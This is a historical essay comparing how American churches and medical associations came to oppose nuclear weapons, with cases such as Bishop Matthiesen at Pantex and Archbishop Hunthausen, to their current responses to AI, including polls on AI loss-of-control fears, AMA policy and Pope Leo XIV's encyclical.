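In 1982 people disagreed about how likely nuclear war was, but they argued mostly about policy. Weinberger and the freeze campaigners both believed that nuclear war could happen and would be terrible, so a church that said so contradicted nobody in power. With AI, people also disagree about whether there is any danger. A church that warns of losing control of AI is taking a side on a question of fact, against a president whom many of its members may have voted for.

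The two risks also differ in who gave the warnings. Officials responsible for nuclear weapons tried to reassure the public while outsiders warned of the danger. In September 2026, the heads of the companies building frontier AI were among those warning about it, while the president offered reassurance.

The contrast is sharpest for loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. LeCun and Prescod-Weinstein also fear misuse. An institution whose members are divided could therefore warn about deliberate misuse much as it once warned about nuclear war. It could also say that AI should stay under human control without estimating the chance that it won't.

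Between 3 and 6 November 2026, researchers asked 1,800 Russian adults almost directly whether the danger was real, by asking if fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 59 percent considered the fears justified, though only 18 percent were definite, and 31 percent considered them exaggerated.

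### Do the benefits of AI explain the difference?

AI might cure diseases, speed up science and make many people richer. Nuclear weapons offered nothing comparable. Their only large benefit was deterrence, and people who disputed that benefit thought the weapons did no good at all. The freeze would not have deprived any patient of treatment, because it left nuclear medicine and power stations alone. It is harder to slow frontier AI without also delaying its benefits, since the same model may help one person design a drug and another design a pathogen.

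The surveys give little support to the idea that people doubt the danger because they want the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances, but most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted development slowed rather than stopped. Among the researchers in the Cybernews survey, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, although nearly two thirds found a major risk from self-improving systems at least somewhat plausible. Most of the public doesn't expect much benefit anyway. In the ABC/Post poll, only 20 percent saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 57 percent called it bad for society.

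The benefits matter more to the choice of remedy. Supporters of deterrence valued nuclear weapons because they thought the weapons prevented nuclear war, so persuading them otherwise would have removed their reason for keeping the weapons. But people who agree on all the facts about AI, and fully accept the danger, can still want to continue developing it for the sake of new medicines. A medical association would feel this conflict strongly, because if AI can find cures, some patients will die during a slowdown who would otherwise have been saved.

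Whether an AI takeover is a real danger remains in dispute, probably more because no event like Hiroshima has demonstrated it than because people hope to benefit from AI. That hope may still give some people a motive to deny the danger, as the wish to beat China may do for Trump. But Weinberger also had a strong motive to play down nuclear war, and after Hiroshima he could not have called the destruction of a city a hoax.

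## What members stood to lose

New medicines would benefit everyone, but members of a church or medical association may also have a personal stake, such as a job. Here a member interest means income, working tools, investments or standing that a particular policy would reduce. Someone can therefore use a technology every day and have no member interest in a rule about how companies develop it, if the rule would take nothing from them.

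Leaders also have interests, mainly their posts and reputations, and so does the institution itself, which employs people, buys equipment and invests money. These interests can conflict. If a hospital replaces some of its doctors with software, it saves money but the doctors lose income.

### Who earned a living from warheads?

Most church members and doctors seem to have had little to lose from nuclear disarmament. In 1981 about 2,400 people worked at Pantex, the Texas plant that did the final assembly of all American nuclear weapons. Laboratories, shipyards and missile factories employed many more, but all these workers were still a small minority in churches and synagogues, which had more than 100 million members. Most doctors had even less to lose, because their practices did not depend on nuclear weapons.

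Victor Sidel, a founder of Physicians for Social Responsibility, argued that the arms race was already harming doctors and patients because governments could have spent the money on health care and other social needs. He called this "Destruction before Detonation", since the weapons did harm even if nobody fired them. Alexander recalls that Sidel lectured with a metronome ticking, or with coins dropping into a bucket to represent the money spent on the arms race. If Sidel was right, medicine stood to gain from disarmament.

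Sidel's argument holds only if the money saved would have gone to health. Congress could just as easily have cut taxes or bought conventional weapons. The Catholic bishops accepted that NATO would need an adequate non-nuclear defence before it gave up first use, and such a defence might have cost more than the missiles. Sidel's point is still a good answer to anyone who thought the arms race cost nothing, but it doesn't show that a freeze would have increased health spending.

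The economist Lloyd Dumas made a similar argument to Pantex's neighbours at a citizens' hearing in Amarillo in August 1982. He blamed military spending since the Second World War for the country's unemployment and inflation (The Texas Observer (1982)). Even if he was right about the economy, a Pantex worker who lost his job would have lost his wages immediately, while any national gain would have come later and his share of it would have been tiny.

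### Amarillo

Leroy Matthiesen became bishop of Amarillo in 1980. He had earlier been pastor of St Francis, a rural parish next to the Pantex plant. In a 1981 talk, quoted in National Catholic Reporter's *Matthiesen, antinuclear activist-bishop, dies at 88*, he said he had lived beside the plant for 33 years and done nothing about it. Then a Catholic employee and his wife came to see him because they had begun to think the man's work was wrong.

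Part of the long local silence came from secrecy. Pantex employees told their families that they made soap, which was believable because the soap company Procter & Gamble ran the plant. According to *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, residents believed this until 1969, when Pantex announced in a local newspaper that it produced nuclear weapons. By the 1980s, ignorance could no longer explain the silence.

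In August 1981 the Reagan administration decided to produce neutron warheads, which release more radiation than other nuclear weapons and do less damage to buildings. Pantex would assemble them. Matthiesen responded on 21 August with a short statement that mostly argued against the decision, but in one sentence he urged people who produced and stockpiled nuclear bombs to consider what they were doing, "to resign from such activities, and to seek employment in peaceful pursuits". He told The Texas Observer (1981) that he thought he was the first Catholic bishop to raise the issue, and that in a conservative and patriotic area this was "not a popular stance".

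All of Matthiesen's fellow Catholic bishops in Texas supported him the next month. Many local people did not, and some accused him of being a Russian spy. In an interview with peace activists published in Sojourners, he said the appeal had seemed a logical conclusion from the general condemnations of the arms race that he and others had been making. He had not expected people to accuse him of abandoning religion and "meddling in personal lives".

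Pantex workers had strong reasons to stay. By the summer of 1982 the plant was the largest industrial employer in the Texas Panhandle, with 2,500 workers and an annual budget of $90 million (Holley 1982, in *How Much Is Enough?*). National unemployment was 9.8 percent, and two other plants in the area were about to close. Eloy Ramos, a father of four, is the only worker known to have resigned over the bishop's appeal. He said he felt honoured to be the first to quit.

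Catholic Family Services, the diocese's charity, lost more than the Pantex plant did. Matthiesen had created a fund to help workers who wanted to leave Pantex, and the charity offered them job counselling. Many Pantex employees then cancelled their gifts to the United Way of Amarillo because it funded several of the charity's other programmes, though not the counselling (The Battalion's *Charity continues job counseling* (1982)).

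In February 1982 the board of Catholic Family Services tried to make peace by returning a $10,000 donation from the bishop, although he had not reserved the money for Pantex workers. It continued the counselling, on the grounds that it had offered the same service to others for years. The compromise apparently failed, since Time's *U.S. bishops tackle El Salvador, nukes, poverty and abortion* reports that the United Way cut off a $61,000 annual grant.

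The heaviest known financial loss fell on a charity whose clients had no part in the dispute. Most of the people who caused it were probably not Catholic, since Catholics made up only 12 percent of the diocese's population in the late 1990s (Schaeffer 1999, *A Tale of Two Bishops*). A church that depends on money from non-members can therefore lose funds over a position even if its own members accept it.

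Matthiesen kept his post until he retired in 1997, at 75. He became nationally famous, and Life magazine photographed him on a white horse. Schaeffer reports that many people in Amarillo were proud of him, though not all of them liked his stand.

Catholic Family Services later changed its name to Catholic Charities of the Texas Panhandle (Diocese of Amarillo's *Catholic Charities of the Texas Panhandle*). In 2025 the Pantex plant gave $81,000 to nine local non-profit groups, including $9,856 to the charity (Pantex (2025)), nearly the same dollar amount the charity had once returned to the bishop. A future bishop who repeated Matthiesen's appeal might put this money at risk, though nothing suggests that the grant was meant to buy silence.

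### Seattle

Some of the warheads assembled at Pantex went by train to the Trident submarine base at Bangor, about 20 miles west of Seattle. The city's archbishop, Raymond Hunthausen, had followed developments at the base since 1976, when he met Jim Douglass, a former theologian organising protests against it. On 12 June 1981 Hunthausen told a Lutheran conference that Trident was "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound" and urged people to refuse to pay taxes for nuclear weapons.

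Some months later he concluded that he had to do so himself, and in 1982 he announced that he would withhold half of his income tax. His income was only $10,000 a year, and he admitted that his taxes would not pay for "a single bolt or screw" (Seattle Weekly's *The Seattle Archbishop Who Fought for Peace on Earth* (1983)). He gave the money to a peace fund. The government then took the unpaid tax out of his wages, with his cooperation (Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Bishop’ Is Outspoken Liberal* (1986)), so he presumably paid that half twice.

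The region depended heavily on the defence industry, and Hunthausen's words offended many people. Seattle Weekly thought that the comparison with Auschwitz might have alienated more people than it convinced. One observer told the newspaper that Hunthausen had lost a lot of potential support by breaking the law. In the Sojourners interview he gave with Matthiesen, Hunthausen said he had not meant to criticise Seattle, only to say that people living near such weapons had a responsibility to speak about them.

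The archdiocese did not suffer financially, at least at first. Between 1981 and 1982 the number of donors to its main fund rose from 18,000 to 26,000, and their gifts rose from $1.83 million to $2.35 million. The average gift fell from about $102 to $90, so the fund may have gained many small donors and lost some large ones, but donors were clearly not boycotting it. We can't tell from these figures how much people would have given if Hunthausen had kept quiet.

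His manner may have helped. Shelley Douglass, who campaigned against Trident with her husband Jim, said that Hunthausen made a point of visiting the parishes that most opposed him, both before and after his protests, and listened while people argued with him. She said most of them "wound up with a very soft spot for the archbishop", though they didn't start refusing to pay taxes (Street Spirit's *The Persecution of the Peacemakers*). Douglass was his friend and ally, so her account may be generous.

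The Vatican investigated Hunthausen in 1983, gave some of his powers to another bishop in 1986, and restored them the next year. It is unclear how much his views on nuclear weapons had to do with this. Conservative Catholics had complained to Rome about worship and moral teaching in Seattle, and he had allowed a group of gay Catholics to celebrate Mass in the cathedral. Seattle Weekly wrote that the investigation did not challenge his stand on arms, but that his fame made him a useful example to others. But National Catholic Reporter names his opposition to deterrence, along with his approach to church matters, as a source of his later trouble.

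### What they asked people to give up

Matthiesen and Hunthausen drew on the same Catholic teaching as the bishops who wrote the 1983 letter, but they met more resistance, largely because they asked more of Catholics. A Pantex worker could hear a sermon against the arms race and keep his job, but he would lose his wages if he did what his bishop asked.

In their 1983 letter, the American bishops were gentler with defence workers. They wrote that those who left the industry for reasons of conscience should find support in the church, and that those who stayed should find guidance there too. This was reasonable for bishops who accepted deterrence for the time being, and it spared most dioceses a fight like the one in Amarillo. So members had little to lose partly because the institutions chose to ask little of them, and not only because of the nuclear issue itself.

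Two cases can't show how often exposure kept church leaders quiet. We know about Matthiesen and Hunthausen because they spoke. A bishop who lived near a missile factory and said nothing would have left much less evidence, and Matthiesen's 33 years of silence suggest there were others like him. Silence also fit local opinion in Amarillo, where some polls found that 82 percent of people approved of the plant's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hush-Hush Bomb Plant Chills Out* (1993).

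### How far doctors and churches depend on AI

Far more doctors use AI than ever worked with anything connected to warheads. The American Medical Association reported in February 2025 that 66 percent of the physicians it surveyed had used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent in 2023. Much of this use was for paperwork, with about a fifth using AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. Twelve percent used it to help with diagnosis.

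Hospitals' spending on AI is growing fast but is still small. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that American health-care organisations spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, nearly three times as much as the year before. That is less than 0.1% of the more than $1.5 trillion that Americans spend on hospital care each year. A hospital could lose the money it has spent on AI without much trouble, but losing the staff time that the tools save would matter more.

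Churches have a stake in AI through their hospitals, universities and clergy. Catholic hospitals treat about one in seven American hospital patients, according to the Catholic Health Association, so they are likely to buy a sizable share of the AI sold to hospitals. Catholic universities buy AI tools for their staff and students, and also train people for jobs that AI may change. In a 2025 survey by Exponential, an American network for starting new churches, nearly two thirds of pastors who prepared sermons said they used AI to help. Pastors who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than most, and those who lost the tool could go back to writing sermons the way they did a few years ago.

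Investments are harder to give up. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A church pension fund or university endowment with half its money in a fund that tracked this index would have about a sixth of its assets in these seven companies. Many church investors refuse to hold shares in weapons makers, which has little effect on their returns. Excluding companies that make up a third of the index would be much riskier for retired pastors' pensions.

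These companies also sell phones, cars, advertising and office software, so a limit on frontier AI would threaten only part of their value. But nobody knows how large that part is, and trustees have a legal duty to protect the fund. A church's pension board could therefore have a stronger interest in AI's success than any church member does. The Vatican's contacts with AI companies give church leaders a different interest, in access and influence.

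Doctors also have their own jobs to think about. In August 2026 the AMA published guidance on doctors' role in the age of AI. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "have to be in the loop", meaning that a doctor must take part in decisions about care. The same week, former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors took the opposite view in an opinion piece in an AMA medical journal. They expected AI to be ready to do some medical work on its own by 2030 and thought that keeping humans in the loop might make care worse (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

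This dispute shows that the AMA's leaders take the possibility of replacement seriously, but it is only indirect evidence of how many doctors fear it. A surgeon probably has less reason to worry than a doctor who mostly reads scans. Priests have even less, at least in churches where only a priest can celebrate the sacraments.

### Silence, working conditions and first-hand knowledge

People with a stake in a technology may keep quiet about its dangers, complain only about how it affects their own work, or learn something on the job that makes them worry about more than their work. All three happened at Pantex. Most employees said nothing in public for decades. At a meeting on workers' compensation in June 2000, several raised concerns about their jobs, their health and the environment, which were separate from the question of whether anyone should build the weapons. A Pantex employee, rather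 than a peace campaigner, moved Matthiesen to speak.

Doctors who use AI have spoken up about it, but much of what their association, the American Medical Association (AMA), has said concerns working conditions. Under existing AMA policy, doctors should not have to pay for AI systems without adequate compensation or be penalised for declining to use them while standards are unsettled, and developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability when the systems fail. One doctor, Tyroch (2026), went further in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* and proposed that the AMA write model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care and from getting its own medical licence.

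A rule that keeps doctors in charge may protect patients as well as doctors' salaries, and a patient harmed by an unsupervised AI system also wants somebody to be liable. But if AI becomes better than doctors at some task, patients would be better off without the rule, while doctors would still have an interest in keeping it.

An organization that focuses on these workplace questions can feel that it has dealt with AI without ever considering catastrophe. Nuclear weapons were not part of doctors' work, so doctors had no working conditions to negotiate, and any who wanted to discuss the weapons had to talk about war.

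On the other hand, doctors have firsthand knowledge of AI that they never had of missiles. According to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), delegates to the AMA's 2026 meeting discussed errors in medical notes written by AI and insurers' use of opaque software to deny payment for treatment. A doctor who has found a false statement in an AI-written note knows without expert help that these systems can be wrong.

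Such knowledge is mostly about ordinary mistakes, and an error in a note is far from a system that escapes human control. Doctors are better placed to judge whether supervision works. AMA policy says that a qualified physician should usually be able to override an AI system's output. In practice that physician may be tired, have dozens of notes to approve, and be losing the skill needed to spot an error. The August opinion piece also described AI as a threat to doctors' skills. Anyone who plans to keep advanced AI under human control faces the same difficulty with much more at stake, so doctors' experience is relevant evidence, although it doesn't tell us whether an AI system would ever try to resist control.

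### Would a limit take anything away?

If the government stopped companies from training any system more capable than today's, the software that writes up a doctor's visit notes and the program that helps a radiologist read scans would still work. By the definition at the start of this section, a doctor who values these tools has no interest in opposing such a limit. But she would lose future improvements, perhaps including cures for her patients. Doctors in the 1940s had similar hopes for radioisotopes.

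Many medical tools run on general-purpose models that belong to frontier companies. If a limit on training new models kept a company from selling better ones, the company might raise its prices or stop supporting old models. A limit that also covered using the most capable models could remove a tool that doctors already have. A church pension fund might lose money as soon as investors heard about the limit, whatever happened to the software.

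Some members would gain from a limit on AI development. A doctor who fears that AI will replace her by 2030 has a reason to support one, since it might protect her income. Her hospital may have the opposite interest, because it could save money by employing fewer doctors. Surveys of how many doctors use AI are therefore weak evidence of how many would resist a limit.

Members probably don't see it this way. "Slowing AI down" sounds like a threat to the AI people already use, and few doctors have reason to learn how training a new model differs from running an old one. An institution can suffer for what people believe it is doing, as when the donors in Amarillo punished a charity for counselling that their money did not pay for.

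People can also misjudge what they would lose from a policy. In 1982 a Pantex worker could reasonably have expected to lose his job if arms were reduced. But after the Cold War the United States dismantled thousands of warheads and needed Pantex to do it. The plant later employed over 3,300 people, more than when Matthiesen made his appeal, and most of them worked on explosives, dismantling or maintenance. Nobody could have promised the workers this in 1982, and the plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado did close.

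A church that wanted limits on frontier AI could say that it was not asking anyone to give up an existing medical tool. Most of its members would lose about as little from those limits as a surgeon would have lost from the nuclear freeze. But some churches have members who work for AI companies, and a pastor who asked them to resign would be asking for the same sacrifice Matthiesen asked of the workers at Pantex.

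## Why the same missions produced little protest before 1980

Most doctors and churchgoers had as little to lose from nuclear disarmament in 1950 as in 1982. Just-war doctrine was already centuries old, doctors already had a duty to protect life, and a great many Americans had read or heard Hersey's account of Hiroshima. Yet hardly any large church or medical association was campaigning against nuclear weapons. This is the strongest objection to the claim that churches and doctors acted because the issue fitted their missions. It fitted them just as well in 1950, so the fit can't by itself explain why they acted later.

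One of the five premises did change. In 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a single atomic bomb and had no missile that could reach the United States, so a nuclear war did not yet threaten every American. By the early 1960s, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles meant that it did. If the issue fully fitted these missions only from then on, the following years are harder to explain, because from 1963 to the late 1970s all five premises held and both arsenals grew, yet protest almost disappeared.

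### Radioisotopes and civil defence

American doctors were studying the survivors of Hiroshima within weeks of Japan's surrender, but they showed little interest in what another bomb would do to an American city. In *Fallout*, Boyer (1998) found that the profession used up its political energy in the late 1940s fighting national health insurance. Alexander remembers the same priority from the years before 1961, along with the view that nuclear issues were political and best left to experts. Boyer was active in the freeze campaign, so he may judge these doctors harshly, but he quotes them at length.

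Doctors were excited about radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements such as iodine and phosphorus, which they could use to diagnose or treat disease. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that also built the bombs, paid for cancer research and about 175 fellowships in the life sciences. In the first half of 1950, the main index of medical journals listed about 250 reports on medical research involving atomic energy. Hygeia, a popular magazine sponsored by the American Medical Association (AMA), had acknowledged in 1947 that atomic weapons were an unhappy development, but said that the power to learn about better health "far outweighs other considerations".

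The commission knew that this research was good publicity, but the medical benefits were real. In the 1940s, the duty to heal gave doctors a reason to think well of atomic energy, and those who welcomed radioisotopes were following that duty as sincerely as the doctors who later opposed the bomb.

Doctors also helped the government prepare for nuclear war. The AMA set up a committee on emergency medical service in 1947 and cooperated in a federal programme that trained physicians for an atomic attack. In November 1951, 250 delegates met in Chicago to discuss topics including stockpiling blood, policing latrines, controlling hysteria and burying radioactive corpses in mass graves. Marcus Kogel, who ran New York City's hospitals, wanted emergency medical centres around the edge of the bombed area, and his staff listed supplies for each one, including a lantern, six sheets and a pint of whiskey.

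These doctors knew what a bomb could do. In 1949 three veterans of the Manhattan Project's medical research admitted in the AMA's journal that American medicine was little better prepared than Nagasaki's had been. Thad Sears, a professor of medicine in Colorado, estimated in 1953 that an attack on a city of half a million would leave 80,000 living casualties after the first day. He concluded that doctors needed a well-organised plan and "adequate rehearsal". The Maine medical journal quoted Hersey's description of Hiroshima's ruined hospitals to show readers what to prepare for. In 1982 the American College of Physicians used the same kind of evidence to argue that such planning was futile.

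Planning made more sense in 1950 than it did later, because an enemy with a few atomic bombs would have left most American hospitals standing. But some doctors were already arguing for prevention. Stafford Warren, in charge of radiological safety at the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini atoll, wrote in *Life* in 1947 that the only defence was "the prevention of atomic war". David Bradley, a young doctor on his team, described the tests in *No Place to Hide*, which sold 250,000 copies by 1950. Bradley told Boyer that no medical group had invited him to lecture. So the argument for prevention had reached a large public long before the physicians' papers of 1962, but the medical profession wasn't interested.

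### What the churches said

The churches said more than the doctors did. In 1946 a commission of the Federal Council of Churches (the forerunner of the National Council), chaired by the theologian Robert Calhoun, called the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible". The commission also proposed that American Christians pay for relief work in the two cities as a token of guilt. Niebuhr reported in *Editorial Note* (1946) that Christians had mostly received the proposal well, though some thought it wrong to express guilt towards an enemy.

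By 1950 the Soviet Union had the bomb too. When President Truman decided in January of that year to develop the hydrogen bomb, the Vatican's newspaper endorsed his decision, according to Time, while the Federal Council's executive committee could not agree. Later that year, during the Korean War, a second commission, led by Bishop Angus Dun, reported to the council. It said that if an enemy used atomic weapons against the United States or its friends, it "could be justifiable" to retaliate with them (Time's *How About the Bomb*).

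The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can condemn a surprise attack on a city and still accept retaliation. But the emphasis changed greatly in four years without any change in doctrine, and the most likely reason is fear of the Soviet Union.

Other clergy were just as divided. Sixty Methodist ministers in Michigan wrote to Truman to protest any use or threat of the bomb. Father Edmund Walsh, a Jesuit at Georgetown University, thought Truman could morally use the bomb first if he had sound reason to believe an attack was ready. He argued that defensive measures had to be proportionate to the danger. In 1983 the Catholic bishops also applied a test of proportionality, but they rejected first use.

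Protestant bodies became more critical as the 1950s went on. In 1954 the World Council of Churches called for the elimination and prohibition of nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes religious bodies of the 1950s and early 1960s as "eloquent critics" of the arms race and nuclear testing. But in the late 1950s, when other groups were asking the government to stop testing, the National Council's board instead asked it for an information programme so that citizens could make up their own minds (Time's *Geo-Theological Year*).

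Theologians who used just-war doctrine often supported a reformed nuclear strategy. *From Just War to Nuclear Pacifism* (Rock, 2018) describes a school of Christian thinkers who held that nuclear war could stay within the doctrine's limits. The Jesuit John Courtenay Murray wrote in 1960 that since a limited nuclear war might be necessary, "it must be made a possibility". When the Kennedy administration announced in 1962 that it would aim more at Soviet forces and less at cities, Paul Ramsey welcomed the change as a step towards respecting the doctrine's rule against deliberately attacking civilians.

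The Catholic Church is the strongest evidence against the view that doctrine led to protest. In his 1963 letter on peace, *Pacem in Terris*, Pope John XXIII asked the nuclear powers to end the arms race, reduce their stockpiles equally and simultaneously, and ban the weapons, which was more than the freeze campaign would ask for. Two years later the Second Vatican Council condemned the destruction of cities. American bishops therefore had recent, specific teaching from the highest authorities in their church. They repeated some of it in 1968 and 1976 but did not begin work on a major letter until 1980.

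### Fallout, and the quiet after 1963

Doctors first protested against fallout, before most of them said much about war. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini spread radioactive ash over nearly 8,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. As testing continued, people learned about strontium 90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium. It fell with the rain, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones.

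Alfred Schwartz, a paediatrician in St Louis, proposed measuring strontium 90 from nuclear tests in baby teeth. By 1962 his group had collected more than 80,000 teeth. Children born in 1957 had fourteen times as much strontium 90 in their teeth as children born in 1949. Nuclear tests were leaving radioactive material in doctors' own patients in peacetime, which made nuclear weapons much easier to regard as a medical problem.

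Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) grew out of the same worry. In March 1961, at a private house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Bernard Lown heard the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker speak about radioactivity. Alexander, who went with him, says PSR came about "almost by accident". Lown's duty to protect life had not been enough to make him think about the issue earlier. He had already campaigned for universal health care and against racial discrimination, but he writes in *Prescription for Survival* that until that evening he had shut his mind to the implications of the nuclear age.

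In 1963 the superpowers agreed to test only underground. Fallout from their tests mostly stopped, and most of the protest ended too. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) turned to Vietnam and domestic issues until the group existed almost only as a legal entity. It survived because a doctor named Richard Feinbloom maintained its non-profit status.

Boyer points out that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, though a moratorium had covered more than half of the earlier period. Both sides kept building new weapons, and some American missiles could carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads. But when Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and only 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

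Boyer gives several reasons for the lack of protest. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, underground tests produced no images for television, nuclear strategy had become too technical for most citizens to follow, and the Vietnam War occupied the people who might otherwise have protested. He rejects the idea that military contractors had lulled the public, because their influence had been strong since the early 1950s while protest rose and fell. The same reasoning suggests that the missions of churches and doctors do not fully explain the protest, since they also stayed the same while it rose and fell.

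### What else could explain the return of protest?

*Medical profession and nuclear war* found that health professionals usually became active in response to government policies that increased the perceived risk of nuclear war. This fits their activism during the fallout years, its decline during the Vietnam War and its revival in the early 1980s, when a return to civil defence planning provoked many doctors. *Churches and nuclear deterrence* attributes the churches' change of attitude to similar causes.

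British doctors provide a partial check on the idea that alarm comes before protest, because they had different leaders and a different government. They launched the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons in 1980, also at a time of rising tension between the superpowers (*‘Treatment Not Trident’*). More recently, *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Haines, Helfand and colleagues, 2023), a joint editorial in medical journals around the world, cited growing tensions between nuclear-armed states and called on health professionals to warn of the danger of nuclear war. An editorial is much less than a campaign, but its timing also fits the idea that alarm comes first.

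Fear alone does not decide what people do, however. Americans were also frightened in 1950, but doctors responded by joining the civil defence effort. Whether people protested may have depended on whom they blamed for the danger. In 1950 it seemed to come from Moscow, so helping the government looked like the way to reduce it. In the fallout years and again under Reagan, many people thought their own government's policies were adding to the danger. The medical study's reference to government policies, and not only to fear, is therefore important.

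New leaders probably mattered in some institutions. Helen Caldicott revived PSR, and Archbishop Jean Jadot, the Vatican's representative in Washington from 1973 to 1980, helped bring younger and more progressive men into the American hierarchy. But only nine bishops voted against the 1983 letter, so many of the older ones must have supported it. New Catholic bishops also can't explain why Lutherans, Methodists and British doctors acted at about the same time. And Lown's convictions stayed the same, yet he led physicians against nuclear war in 1961 and again in 1980, with a long lull between.

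A change in doctrine explains the lack of protest better for Catholics than for anyone else. During the First World War, the American authorities imprisoned Ben Salmon, a Catholic who refused to fight because of the church's just-war teaching, and sentenced him to death. Fahey writes in *Catholic Conscience and Nuclear Weapons* that the idea of Catholics refusing military service with their church's approval appeared only after the Second World War. The Second Vatican Council then told Catholics to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude", and Vietnam led many Christian leaders to doubt both the morality and the usefulness of American force. These changes made a critical letter possible. They don't explain the fifteen-year delay after the council, although the church may have needed part of that time to absorb the new teaching and replace its leaders.

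Organisation and money mattered too, though the evidence on money is thinner. Caldicott could build on PSR, which still existed on paper, and some of its old members came back. Religious peace groups were ready to publish Forsberg's proposal in 1980. In the 1940s, much of the money for atomic medicine came from the Atomic Energy Commission, and several of the doctors who played down the danger of radiation had links to it. This may explain why some specialists were so reassuring, but it is less likely to explain the position of the state medical societies, most of whose members had no such grants.

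### How much was left for fit to do

For most of the 35 years after Hiroshima, churches and medical professions had the same missions but did little about nuclear war, so fit alone was not enough to produce protest. Perceived danger, especially danger that people blamed on their own government, best explains when protest grew.

An issue's fit with an institution's mission may still affect how quickly the institution acts and how it words its position, once something else has made it want to act. The AMA passed its resolution nine months after the first congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and the American College of Physicians adopted its paper four months later. That is fast for large professional bodies, and the doctors' existing belief in prevention probably helped. Confirming this would require a comparison with bodies that were equally alarmed but had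 no such belief. The wording of the statements is weaker evidence, because an institution will cite its own principles whatever it decides.

The doctors of 1982 also had an advantage because PSR had already interpreted the duty to protect life as a duty to prevent nuclear war. In 1950 the New England Journal of Medicine published suggestions for giving first aid to atomic bomb casualties, and the AMA's secretary, George Lull, wrote that physicians were taking "the leading role in national preparedness for an atomic war". The New England Journal published PSR's case for prevention in 1962.

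Larger weapons partly explain why doctors turned against planning for nuclear war, since planning for hydrogen bombs was much less reasonable than planning for atomic ones. But Sears had predicted more casualties than any city could handle and still asked for a rehearsal. Someone had to argue that such figures were a reason to stop planning. A small group of doctors had made that argument twenty years before 1982, which is partly why the issue fitted medicine easily by then.

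Almost any profession can argue that addressing a great danger is part of its mission. In 1947 the University of Maine's College of Agriculture published a pamphlet arguing that its agricultural extension workers could play a key role in the quest for peace. Nobody now calls nuclear war a natural issue for extension workers, perhaps only because they did not go on to lead a campaign.

The churches had condemned attacks on cities since the 1940s, so advocates did not have to create the rule against attacking civilians. They did help to change the churches' judgement about everything short of such attacks. Murray and Ramsey had thought that governments could keep a nuclear war limited, but the bishops of 1983 doubted it.

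### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true. They do lead to different expectations about the records of churches and professional bodies.

| If this mattered most | We should find |
|---|---|
| Fit with the mission | Bodies with specific teaching from before 1979 acted sooner than equally alarmed bodies without it |
| Perceived danger | Resolutions rose and fell with public fear, and bodies with and without such teaching behaved much alike |
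| New leaders | Bodies changed their position after a change of leadership, even in calm years |
| Reinterpretation by advocates | The new account of the mission appeared in campaigners' writing first and in official documents later |

The doctors' record is fairly clear on the last point, because campaigners made the argument first. For Catholics, the order was closer to the reverse.

The effect of leaders would be easiest to test inside one church. A historian could compare dioceses that received a new bishop in the 1970s with those that kept their old one, and see which were more likely to set up peace programmes before Reagan took office.

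To test whether fit with their missions led churches and doctors to protest, someone would have to compare them with other professions. Engineers, accountants and lawyers lived through the same alarm in the early 1980s, and their associations also kept minutes and passed resolutions. If those associations took up nuclear war about as early and as often as medical associations did, the duty to protect life probably made little difference.

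## How churches and medical bodies have responded to AI

Churches and medical bodies are still deciding how to respond to AI, so historians can observe their reasoning directly instead of reconstructing it from old minutes and drafts, as they must for nuclear war. The Catholic Church has been the most active of the large churches, and its main document on AI deals with dignity, work, power and war. The large medical associations have mostly treated AI as a tool for doctors. Calls to limit frontier AI have come mainly from individual clergy, a few authors in medical journals and a new group of physicians.

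### Pope Leo's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out or updates the church's teaching. The date was the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial capitalism, which began modern Catholic social teaching. Two Vatican departments had already published a long note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* treats the note as ethical groundwork and the encyclical as having the full authority of the church's social teaching.

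Leo spends two chapters on principles that earlier popes developed for other problems. They include the common good, solidarity, and subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions to the smallest body that can make them well. He applies them to AI mostly in chapters three to five. He keeps returning to two building projects in the Bible. The tower of Babel represents a few people gathering power for themselves, and the walls of Jerusalem, which Nehemiah rebuilt by giving each family a stretch to repair, represent shared work.

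Leo's argument rests mostly on human dignity. He objects to an outlook that values people for their efficiency and treats weakness as a fault to remove. He thinks AI spreads this outlook, since technology is never neutral and someone has to choose its data and aims. He therefore doubts that "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values, is enough if a few companies choose those values without consulting anyone else. Someone who worries about losing control of AI could agree but still point out that no one yet knows how to align a very capable system with any values.

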